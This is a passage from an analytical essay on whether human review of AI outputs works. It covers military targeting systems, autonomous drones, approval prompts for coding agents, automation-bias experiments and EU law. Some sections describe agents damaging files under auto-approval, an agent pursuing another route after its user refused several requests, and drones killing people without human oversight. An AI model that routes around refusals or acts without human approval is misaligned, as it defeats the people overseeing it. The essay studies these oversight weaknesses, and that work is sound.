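If the reports are right, the reviewers were short of time because their superiors wanted speed, not because the army lacked staff. An earlier +972 investigation, into how the army produced bombing targets in general, reported a rise from 50 targets a year to 100 a day. At half an hour each, 100 targets need 50 hours of review, or about six people working eight-hour shifts, which an army at war could provide. One of that investigation's sources said that the army judged staff by how many targets they generated. Amoroso and colleagues add that someone who wrongly accepts the machine's advice can blame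 the machine, but can expect personal blame for wrongly overriding it.

The Israeli military denies most of this. It told the Guardian that it uses no AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database that cross-references intelligence sources on members of armed groups, not a list of people whom soldiers may attack. As with Gospel, it said that its rules require an analyst to make an independent check and a commander to assess civilian harm.

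The reply describes what the rules require, while the magazine's sources describe what people did, so both could be accurate. The IDF gave no figure for how long a review takes, and outsiders cannot check the anonymous sources' accounts. Amoroso and colleagues conclude that the practice violated the duty to take precautions in attack, but this holds only if the reports are true. Records of when analysts opened and closed each file would be better evidence than either side's statements.

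### A thousand targets in a day

The US military says it hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the campaign it began on 28 February 2026. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, called the assault nearly double the scale of the 2003 attack on Iraq, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). The U.S. Department of Defense's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) gives a total of more than 11,000 targets by 28 March. This averages about 380 a day, so the first day's count was well over twice the average.

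The average time reviewers had for each target is unknown because nobody has published the number of reviewers. It can't be found by dividing 24 hours by 1,000 targets, which gives 86 seconds each, because reviewers can work in parallel and much of the work came earlier. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, explains that analysts compile lists of fixed sites over decades and that reviewers look at them again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike.

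DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* reports that Cooper said humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and that AI had cut processes from hours or days to seconds, but that he did not name the tools. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that the Maven Smart System combined radar, imagery and intercepted communications into one picture, identified the unit best placed to strike and proposed how to do it. After an attack, it could read the damage reports and draw up a new list of targets within minutes.

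CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes an earlier demonstration in which 20 people using Maven did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. The smaller staff also left fewer people who might notice a mistake. If 20 people each worked one twelve-hour shift and did nothing else, they could spend about 14 minutes on each of 1,000 targets.

One of the first day's targets was a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The strike killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The Pentagon has not released its investigation, but officials involved in it described the findings in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The targeting database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, although satellite images had shown the school's separate walls and entrances for years. An analyst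 noticed the changes as early as 2019 but logged them in a system that did not feed the targeting database.

The officials partly blamed a compressed schedule. With Maven, staff prepared in minutes the kind of target list that had once taken hours. Some personnel expected the software to flag outdated information. Its maker, Palantir, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also dismantled most of the Pentagon's units for reducing civilian harm, cutting Central Command's team from ten people to one, and nobody from these units reviewed the site.

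Albergotti's sources instead blame the people who built the lists, and say that AI would probably have caught the change in the images. Three people told CNN that officials had ignored the targeting platform's repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, for "expediency" (relayed in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026)). This is hard to reconcile with the staff who were waiting for the software to warn them, unless different people saw different screens.

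No published account shows that an AI system chose the school by itself. There is better evidence that reviewers were short of time, but more time would have helped only if a reviewer had checked something other than the database entry. A current photograph or an internet search could have exposed the error. Either check would have taken a few minutes for one site, but repeating the search for 1,000 sites would have taken many hours, more than the schedule allowed.

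### When the link goes

A veto also has to reach the machine. In Ukraine both sides jam the radio signals that connect drones to their pilots. Once the signal is lost, the pilot can no longer veto what the drone does, however alert they are.

Designers can decide in advance what a drone does if it loses contact with its pilot. It can abort its mission and land, continue to a target the pilot has already chosen, or search for a target itself. If it continues, a human has still chosen the target, but nobody can cancel the attack. The 2012 version of the US Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons prohibited semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from engaging targets that an operator had not selected before contact was lost.

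In June 2026 a report emerged of a test two years earlier in which drones had searched for targets on their own. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, described the test to New Scientist. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays his account that the drones had a "Terminator mode" and killed Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar without human oversight. Other accounts say that the test involved ten drones and killed two soldiers, and that the operators had told the drones to destroy everything they met. Nobody has confirmed the test independently. Small Wars Journal also reports that Ukraine's rules forbid fully autonomous targeting at the final stage, though Tom's Hardware reports that officials and defence companies have discussed relaxing them.

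The evidence for a Russian strike a few weeks later is stronger, because investigators had wreckage. On 6 July a drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, which summarises reporting by The New York Times, operators sent the drone to the station and its onboard software then selected a target. Its developers had apparently trained it to recognise propane tanks, but it failed to get round a building and missed them. The wreckage contained a small Nvidia computer but no antenna for remote control. The conclusion that the software selected the target comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, who are a party to the war, but the missing antenna is hard to explain otherwise.

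The Russian drone could not receive a veto. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, the drones in the Ukrainian test were without their communications link, but the article does not say whether jamming or the operators had cut it. Neither report describes jamming that cut off a supervisor in the middle of an attack. But jamming gives designers a reason to build weapons that work without a link, and human control of those weapons ends before takeoff.

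Ukraine also has a volume problem. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief reports that the country's Avengers software can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, which people then validate. At that rate, five reviewers on duty at all times would have 4.2 minutes for each asset. The same article describes Octopus, an interceptor drone that attacks incoming drones without human approval for each interception. The article argues that during a mass attack, waiting for approval could lead to more deaths than letting the interceptors act under rules people set beforehand. It gives no casualty figures, but the limited time for approval supports its reasoning.

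### Permission requests from software agents

Software agents provide better measurements of human approval, because companies can log every answer. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user for approval before it runs a command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Little can be concluded from that rate alone, since most commands are probably harmless.

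Anthropic ran a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these results while making the automated check the default for many users, so it had an interest in how the comparison came out. The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk, but they knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. The drop over a session is the most useful finding, because no deadline forced the testers to hurry.

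In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, a 2026 survey of developers, 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote still often approved at least one kind of action without close review. Among developers aware of an incident or a worrying practice, 70% often approved without close review, compared with 43% of the others. This may be because heavy users hear of more incidents and also approve more.

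*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code that agents had submitted to public projects, and found that approval rose and scrutiny fell. Some of that could be justified trust, if the agents' code was improving. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that users may approve repeatedly because of fatigue or pressure to deliver. One of its interviewees refused several requests, saw the agent continue with another approach, and could not tell whether it still respected the intended boundary.

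Many users stop answering approval requests altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, and in 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the request gave too little information. A user who allows an agent to run a script called "setup.py", for example, approves whatever the script contains, and understanding such a request can take much longer than answering it. The reports cover only sessions that went wrong, so they don't show how often automatic approval leads to damage.

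### Ways to restore the time, and their costs

An organisation that fails either condition can slow down, hire reviewers, limit the number of cases or review only some of them.

Slowing a system down gives people more time to decide when they are short of time because of how the system is designed or used. Amoroso and colleagues suggest designing systems to slow the points at which people make high-stakes judgements. But slowing down also loses the benefits of speed. US planners wanted to paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, and a slower campaign would have given Iran time to move its launchers and fire them. Slowing down is not an option when the attack itself sets the pace, as with an incoming rocket. A car can ask its driver for help sooner, but it will then ask more often and must drive safely for longer while it waits.

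The cost of reviewers rises in proportion to the number of cases. Keeping one seat occupied all week takes at least four people working 40 hours each, so the 21 reviewers on duty in the table require about 90 employees, and the 208 require nearly 900. Their wages cancel much of the saving that made the AI attractive. Adding reviewers also doesn't help when the veto window is short, because four people cannot notice a rocket four times faster than one.

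An advantage of limiting the number of cases is that it shows openly how many people can review. An office that allows half an hour for each review and has five reviewers on duty around the clock would accept 240 cases a day and leave the rest undone. In war, this would let some lawful targets escape, and in a public office it would make applicants wait. Someone must also decide which cases go first, and if the software ranks them, a limit meant to protect human judgement gives the ranking more influence. Amoroso and colleagues report that the International Committee of the Red Cross has called for limits on how long, how widely and on what scale autonomous weapons operate.

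The least demanding response is to have people review only selected cases, and software companies are adopting it. Anthropic's automated check lets routine commands through and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user, and after three blocks in a row it goes back to asking for approval each time. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The Cipher Brief's article recommends a similar division for war, with human approval for slow, serious decisions and supervised automation for fast defensive ones.

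If a filter passes 500 of 10,000 daily cases to five reviewers, each case gets 14.4 minutes of review instead of 43 seconds. But suppose that 100 of the 10,000 are dangerous and the filter catches 89 of them, as in Anthropic's test. The other 11 would have no human in the loop, and nobody would know which they were, so even perfect reviewers could not catch them. Filtering may still work far better than having tired people look at everything.

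A filter also depends on the accuracy of its information. The Minab school was listed in the database as a Revolutionary Guard facility, so a filter that relied on that entry would have had no basis for sending it for closer review. According to a person familiar with the work who spoke to the Los Angeles Times, Palantir gave Maven the ability after the strike to re-examine the underlying intelligence for inconsistencies, and it has already caught some anomalies.

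## How well people catch errors in AI output

Reviewers with plenty of time still miss errors, because seeing the output affects what they notice. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes errors of commission, where people act on wrong advice, from errors of omission, where they fail to act because the system raised no alarm. Errors of commission are the main risk for someone who approves each output, while errors of omission are the main risk for a supervisor who relies on alerts.

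*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes two experiments in which radiologists often missed errors in AI output. In the first, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms (breast X-rays) alongside a rating that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, the least experienced got 20% right and the most experienced 46%. In the second, ten British screening readers looked at cancers that an AI had missed. They found a median of 71% alone and 39% with the AI's prompts.

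These studies included far more AI errors than a working system would make, and no patient depended on the answers. They show that experts are susceptible to automation bias, but not how often it occurs in a clinic. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence was much weaker when experts did their own kind of work than when paid online participants did tasks such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the size of the bias also depends on the interface and on whether people are accountable for the result.

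### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this problem is hard to solve through design. She described industrial plants and flight decks where designers automated whatever they could and left the operator to monitor the system and take over when it failed. The designers installed the automation because it did the work better than the operator, but they relied on the operator to judge whether it was working properly.

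People are bad at watching for rare events. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers doing an artificial version of baggage screening missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. People may therefore miss a larger share of an AI system's errors as the system becomes more reliable.

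Taking over is also difficult because operators lose skills they do not use, and they have to step in when something unusual has happened, which is when they need those skills most. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training operators.

In one randomised trial of colonoscopy, software that points out possible growths raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, from 40% to 55%. But using such software may make doctors worse at finding adenomas without it. Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies that experienced doctors in four Polish centres did without the software. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of these procedures before the centres introduced the software and in 22.4% in the three months afterwards. Sánchez treats this as an early signal, because a before-and-after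 comparison cannot rule out a change in the mix of patients. If the loss is real, a clinic whose software stops working would find fewer adenomas than if it had never used the software.

### When review adds errors

Reviewers also override correct outputs. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification.

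For a yes-or-no task, three numbers determine whether review helps:

- *e* is the system's error rate.
- *d* is the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects.
- *f* is the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrides.

final error rate = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

The total number of errors after review is the number the reviewer leaves uncorrected plus the number the reviewer introduces. Suppose a reviewer corrects 40% of errors and wrongly overrides 4% of correct outputs. In 1,000 cases, a system with a 5% error rate makes 50 errors. The reviewer corrects 20 of them and leaves 30, but also wrongly overrides 38 of the 950 correct outputs, so the total rises from 50 errors to 68.

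| System's error rate | Errors left per 1,000 cases | Errors added by the reviewer | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 | 40 | 4.6% |
| 5% | 30 | 38 | 6.8% |
| 20% | 120 | 32 | 15.2% |

The same reviewer can improve the results of a system that errs often and worsen those of one that errs rarely. Review does more harm than good when the system's error rate is below f/(d + f), where d is the share of errors the reviewer catches and f is the share of correct outputs the reviewer wrongly overrides. For this reviewer, that threshold is about 9%. If the system erred only 1% of the time, the reviewer would have to override fewer than about one in 250 correct outputs for the review to help. An organisation that keeps the same review step while its software improves may therefore not notice when the review starts to do harm.

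The calculation treats d and f as fixed, although both may change as errors become rarer. It also counts every override of a wrong answer as a correction, but when there are more than two possible answers, the replacement may also be wrong.

More importantly, the formula treats all errors as equally bad. In the example with a 5% error rate, the reviewer prevents 20 errors and causes 38, so review is still worthwhile if a prevented error is more than 1.9 times as harmful as a new one. A strike on a misidentified house could easily be that much worse than a missed chance to attack a lawful target.

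*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* shows how much this weighting can matter. Radiologists in the study read 758 mammograms, half of which showed cancer, with and without AI support. With the AI, their total errors fell from 196 to 148 because false alarms dropped from 124 to 53, but they missed 95 cancers instead of 72. If a missed cancer is more than about three times as bad as a false alarm, the AI made these radiologists' overall performance worse.

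### Two experiments on correcting AI

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested how far teachers would correct a wrong grade. The researchers randomly assigned 1,339 teachers in Greece to one of four versions of a grading task. Each teacher saw one student exercise with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10, supposedly from either a colleague or an AI, and a checklist showing which of the answer's five parts were correct. The proposed mark was either too harsh, for work that deserved 8, or too lenient, for work that deserved 2. The researchers measured how far each teacher's own mark was from the fair one, so a teacher who kept the proposed mark would be three points off.

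When the mark was too harsh, teachers ended up 1.39 points from the fair grade if they thought a colleague had set it, and 1.59 points if they thought an AI had. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the estimated gap was 0.30 points, which is the reported 22% increase. The unadjusted increase is about 14%. When the mark was too lenient, whether teachers thought a colleague or an AI had set it made no statistically significant difference.

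The AI label had a real but modest effect. More strikingly, teachers with the answer key in front of them removed only about half of the harsh error even when a colleague had supposedly made it. Some of what looks like deference to machines may be deference to any mark already on the page. Sánchez similarly reports that the same wrong advice misled physicians about equally whether it supposedly came from an AI or a human expert.

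Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers took harshness as a sign of competence. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than for the effect itself, because teachers rated the grader's ability only after choosing a mark, and on average they rated the AI below the human colleague. Teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology appeared to defer more, though the groups' ranges of uncertainty overlap for some of these comparisons. Every proposed mark was wrong, so the experiment cannot show how often teachers change a correct mark to a wrong one.

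Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, measured both kinds of mistake. They showed 2,784 online workers in the United States ten tables of greenhouse-gas emissions from company reports. Beside each table was a figure supposedly extracted by an AI but actually written by the researchers, and the worker had to accept it or flag it as wrong. The first three figures were either all right or all wrong, to create an impression of the AI. The researchers scored only the other seven, four of which were wrong.

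Half the workers had to type in the correct value whenever they flagged an error. Beck and colleagues found that these workers flagged fewer figures and missed more of the wrong ones, as one would expect if people avoid extra effort. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was no worse (68% against 66% for the other workers, a difference that disappeared after statistical adjustment). In the formula's terms, the requirement lowered both d and f, which could be an improvement when the system is usually right.

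Neither the first three tables nor a bonus for the most accurate workers made a meaningful difference. The kind of error mattered far more. Workers caught 82% of mistyped figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but just 31% of errors they could recognise only by understanding the reporting rules, although those rules were on the screen.

Workers with a low opinion of AI were more accurate than those who liked it. But more than half of the scored figures were wrong, which favoured suspicious workers. Someone who flagged every figure without looking would have scored 57%. The sceptics also rejected more correct figures, so they might have done worse than the enthusiasts at checking a system that was right 95% of the time. Fewer than half of the workers had answered the survey about their attitudes, so this result is less certain than the randomised comparisons.

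### Whether people and systems do better together

In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen had online participants predict how criminal defendants and loan applicants would behave, with help from a statistical risk score. The participants could not judge the score's accuracy or their own, and they did not rely on the score more when it performed better. Reviewers like these will override correct and incorrect outputs at about the same rate.

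Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments in a 2024 meta-analysis. People working with AI usually did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people made decisions. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better. The formula predicts this pattern for a reviewer who can't tell good outputs from bad ones.

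Later studies in medicine mostly agree. In a trial by Goh and colleagues that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4, a language model, scored a median of 76%, and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 92%. The trial did not test why the physicians failed to benefit.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, whereas extra information about the patient did. They attribute the lack of improvement to radiologists giving the AI's prediction too little weight and treating it as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

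Skill and training may help people resist bad advice. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Each participant had seven or ten seconds to classify an aircraft as friendly or hostile. They then saw advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. In easier rounds where the AI's advice was wrong, a statistical model estimated the chance of following it at 8% for cadets and 18% for the public.

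The researchers suggest that military education may explain the difference, but the cadets were also far better at the task. They classified 77% of the practice images correctly, while the public classified 52% correctly, barely better than guessing. The gap in resisting bad advice remained after adjustment for practice scores. The public also took the test three years before the cadets, when chatbots were not yet widespread.

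The same paper reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which probably overstates their distrust. The rate is described as covering only trials where the advice contradicted the person's first answer, but the totals are close to the number of all easy rounds with AI advice. If all those rounds were counted, the 45% includes trials in which people already agreed with the advice and had nothing to change.

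### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence that people and AI can work well together comes from a randomised trial of breast screening in Sweden. It assigned about 106,000 women either to AI-supported screening or to the usual procedure, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* that, of all cancers found at screening or before the next round, screening detected 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer got the all-clear.

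This happened with 44% fewer human readings. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, counted 61,248 readings in the AI group and 109,692 in the other group.

The workflow differed from one in which a person approves each AI output. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe it:

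1. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9. Two read those with a score of 10, which made up about a tenth of the total.
3. The radiologists first read the images without the AI's marks on suspicious areas.
4. For scores of 8 to 10, they then switched the marks on and looked again.
5. The radiologists decided whether to recall the woman for more tests, and could refer difficult cases to a meeting of two colleagues.

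The radiologists therefore judged whether the X-ray showed cancer, not whether the AI was right. Because a person read every image, they could find cancers that the AI had scored as low-risk, which an approver who sees only a shortlist could not do. The AI mainly directed the second reader's time to the women most likely to need it. The AI's marks were also easy to check, since the radiologist only had to look at the marked spot.

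However, the radiologists could see the risk score from the beginning and were told to recall the 1% of women with the highest scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, so their judgments were not entirely independent. The trial compared one whole procedure with another, so it can't show whether the gain came from the hidden marks, the second readings or the instruction to recall. It also had no group in which the AI worked alone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* summarises another Swedish study that did include such a comparison. AI alone found 98% as many cancers as two radiologists, and AI with one radiologist found 104% as many. The ranges of uncertainty overlap, so the radiologist's contribution remains unclear.

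The benefit to patients is also less certain than the increase in detection. Screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, 82 cancers appeared between screenings in the AI group and 93 in the other, a difference that Gommers and colleagues found was not statistically significant. Some of the 76 additional cancers might have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. The trial did not measure deaths. Sixteen radiologists, most of them very experienced, did all the readings at one Swedish unit using one AI product.

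### Judging an output whose basis is hidden

Many AI systems give an answer without showing how they reached it. This matters little when a reviewer can check the answer directly. For example, a radiologist can look at the spot the system marked on a scan, and a clerk can compare an extracted figure with the table it came from.

Other outputs can't be checked just by looking at them. If a system rates a defendant as likely to reoffend, no fact available at the time can show whether the rating is right. A reviewer may be able to check a label that marks a man as a militant, but only against intelligence they have time to read. Sánchez suggests this difficulty could explain why doctors gained from AI when detecting growths and cancers but not when diagnosing written cases. Checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, so a doctor who could not have reached the right diagnosis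 may not recognise it either. No trial has tested this explanation directly.

Hospitals rely on specialists whose judgement other doctors cannot retrace, but those doctors can question the specialists and know something about their past performance. A reviewer could similarly rely on an opaque AI system if someone has measured its performance on similar cases. The reviewer would then be trusting that measurement, and would add little by approving each output.

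Individual reviewers are also badly placed to notice that a system performs poorly. Hundreds of American hospitals used a commercial model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Researchers who checked it against 38,455 hospital stays found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Clinicians see these alerts one patient at a time, and although they can dismiss a false alarm, they get no alert for a patient the model missed.

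Some flaws would be invisible even to a reviewer who carefully examined every case. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues audited an algorithm that selected patients for extra care by predicting how much their treatment would cost. Less money goes to Black patients than to equally ill white patients, so the algorithm rated Black patients as needing less help. In a simulation, replacing cost with a measure of illness raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The mistake was choosing to predict cost, and a person checking one prediction would have no reason to question that choice, because the forecast itself could be accurate.

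Reviewers can see the basis of an output and still review it poorly. The Greek teachers had a complete answer key, and the workers who checked emissions figures had the rules on the screen. Transparency makes it possible to find an error, but the reviewer still has to look for it and understand it.

### What the remedies achieve

**Judging before seeing the AI's answer** gives people something to compare it with. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this in 2021, along with designs that delayed the advice or showed it only on request. Participants using these designs followed wrong advice less often than those who simply saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation, though they still followed some of it. They also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most. Kahn's participants also answered first, and wrong advice still changed some of their minds. The main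 drawback is that the person has to do the whole task, so the AI saves little labour. The Swedish trial saved labour by giving fewer cases a second reader, though a person still read every image in full.

**Planted errors** are known mistakes that an organisation mixes in with real outputs. Airport security uses a version of this method, in which software adds pictures of weapons to X-rays of bags. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation bias errors with a system whose accuracy was consistently high than with one whose accuracy varied. Planted errors would make a reliable system seem more variable.

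Planted errors also measure d, and about 100 of them are enough to estimate it to within roughly ten percentage points. Anthropic's test of permission requests used this method. To measure f, the organisation would also have to recheck a sample of the outputs that reviewers overrode.

Too many planted errors could make reviewers suspicious of everything. In ordinary screening, radiologists had found 61% of the cancers in the reader study's 758 mammograms and cleared 98% of the healthy women. In the study, where half the images showed cancer, radiologists without AI found 81% of the cancers but cleared only 67% of the healthy women.

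**Training** has mixed results. In a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in AI still reasoned less accurately when a language model gave them wrong suggestions. The trial cannot show whether training reduced this effect, because every participant had taken the course.

A simple warning may help. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, an experiment with about 200 people, 93% of those who were warned later said they had noticed errors, compared with 82% of the others. But noticing that a system makes errors is easier than catching a particular one. Rigissa Megalokonomou, who worked on the study of Greek teachers, argues in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that people need to see how and when their own judgement is likely to fail. Her team is developing a course on this for teachers.

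Explanations are the usual remedy for opaque AI systems, but they can make wrong outputs more convincing. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Sánchez points out that many explanations are approximations produced by a separate method after the prediction, and that different methods can give conflicting reasons for the same output. An explanation is more useful if the reviewer can check it against something else, such as the document passage a figure came from.

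## How human control becomes a required procedure

Reviewers who miss most errors can still satisfy a rule that calls for human review, because such rules often demand that a review take place and set no standard for what it must catch. Procedural oversight means judging oversight by whether somebody carried out a required step, whatever effect the step had. Human control can shrink to such a step in five stages:

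1. A rule calls for a person to take part in a decision.
2. An organisation meets the rule by adding a sign-off.
3. The record of the sign-off becomes the proof of control.
4. Nobody measures whether the sign-off changes outcomes.
5. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the person who signed.

Human control can become a required procedure without anyone acting in bad faith. Lawmakers want a safeguard that suits thousands of organisations, managers need something to show an inspector, and a signature is easy to collect and store.

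### From a rule to a signature

The American health insurer Cigna went through the first three stages. Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna used software that compared each patient's diagnosis with the tests and procedures the company accepted for that diagnosis, and company doctors signed the resulting denials in batches. In 2023 ProPublica reported, from internal documents, that these doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months and had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

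Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the software sped up payment for routine tests, and that nobody lost care because the patients had already been treated. The software matched codes by fixed rules and was far simpler than most current AI. Still, a doctor cannot open a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so the signature could add almost nothing to what the software had determined. By the causal test, the doctors were fully in the loop, since no denial went out without them.

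Polish job centres had similar trouble with a scoring system that, from 2014, sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish rights group, they did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. Like the approval rate for Claude Code's requests, that figure alone doesn't show how carefully the clerks checked. To find out, somebody would have had to assess a sample of the same people independently.

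Some organisations do not know whether they will collect such evidence. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed ten officials about ten Pentagon AI projects, including tools that identify targets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six said their teams had identified risks in using the projects operationally, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the projects continuously after deployment. A 2021 Pentagon memo encourages such monitoring. The survey covered only a small share of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Some of the ten were at an early stage, so the three officials may not have known simply because nobody had decided yet. But the office that helps to teach the Pentagon's responsible AI guidelines had filled only three of its ten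 posts.

Rule-makers can require human oversight without asking whether people are able to provide it. Ben Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and found that they assume people can oversee the algorithms, an ability the evidence suggests people mostly lack.

### Nine jobs under one label

A sign-off is hard to evaluate if nobody has said what the person is there to do. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price identified nine roles. The tests in the last column below show how much the roles differ, but they do not come from the paper.

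| Role | What the person is for | What would show success |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catching errors and bias, and adjusting to unusual cases | Fewer wrong outcomes |
| Resilience | Stopping the system or taking over when it fails | Successful takeovers in drills and real failures |
| Justificatory | Giving reasons for a decision | Reasons that match how the decision came about |
| Dignitary | Giving affected people a human who considers their case | A real hearing |
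| Accountability | Bearing liability or blame | Power to have acted differently |
| Stand-in | Serving as proof that somebody did something, or representing human values | Often just presence |
| Friction | Slowing the process down | More time before decisions take effect |
| Warm body | Keeping a human in a job | The job still exists |
| Interface | Helping users deal with the system | Users who understand what it does |

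Crootof and colleagues use the term "warm body" for a person whom a rule keeps in place to preserve human work. This can be a legitimate aim, but it gives no reason to expect fewer errors. A regulation that only requires a human in the loop would treat this person the same as someone skilled at correcting errors.

The roles can also conflict. A reviewer whose job is to create friction should take time over each case, while an employer who wants corrections at low cost will ask for speed. Cigna's doctors acted as stand-ins, but a patient who read "reviewed by a doctor" would have assumed they were there to correct errors. DiNapoli borrows Crootof and colleagues' phrase for careless rule-making, "slap a human in it". Crootof and colleagues propose that lawmakers decide which role they want and then give the person the means to perform it. Auditors would then also know what to measure.

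### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least offer human intervention and let the person state a view and contest the decision.

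Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, which gives organisations an incentive to add a human signature. If a person takes part, the decision may fall outside the article, and the affected person then loses the right it gives to contest the decision. European data protection authorities anticipated this in guidelines revised in 2018, which say that a token gesture does not count and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

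In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice closed another way around the rule in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. A woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score asked the bureau to explain the score and delete incorrect data. SCHUFA refused to disclose how it had weighed her information, and argued that the lenders made the decisions. The lender could not explain the score because it had not calculated it. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all consumer loan applications.

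Having a human at the bank therefore did not settle the matter, because the court considered how much the score determined the result. This is close to the concern about systems that shape the options before anyone approves them. But "draws strongly" has no numerical threshold, and a lender could respond by recording other factors beside the score without giving them any weight.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act takes a different approach. It covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and requires their makers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. An overseer must be able to do the following:

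- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
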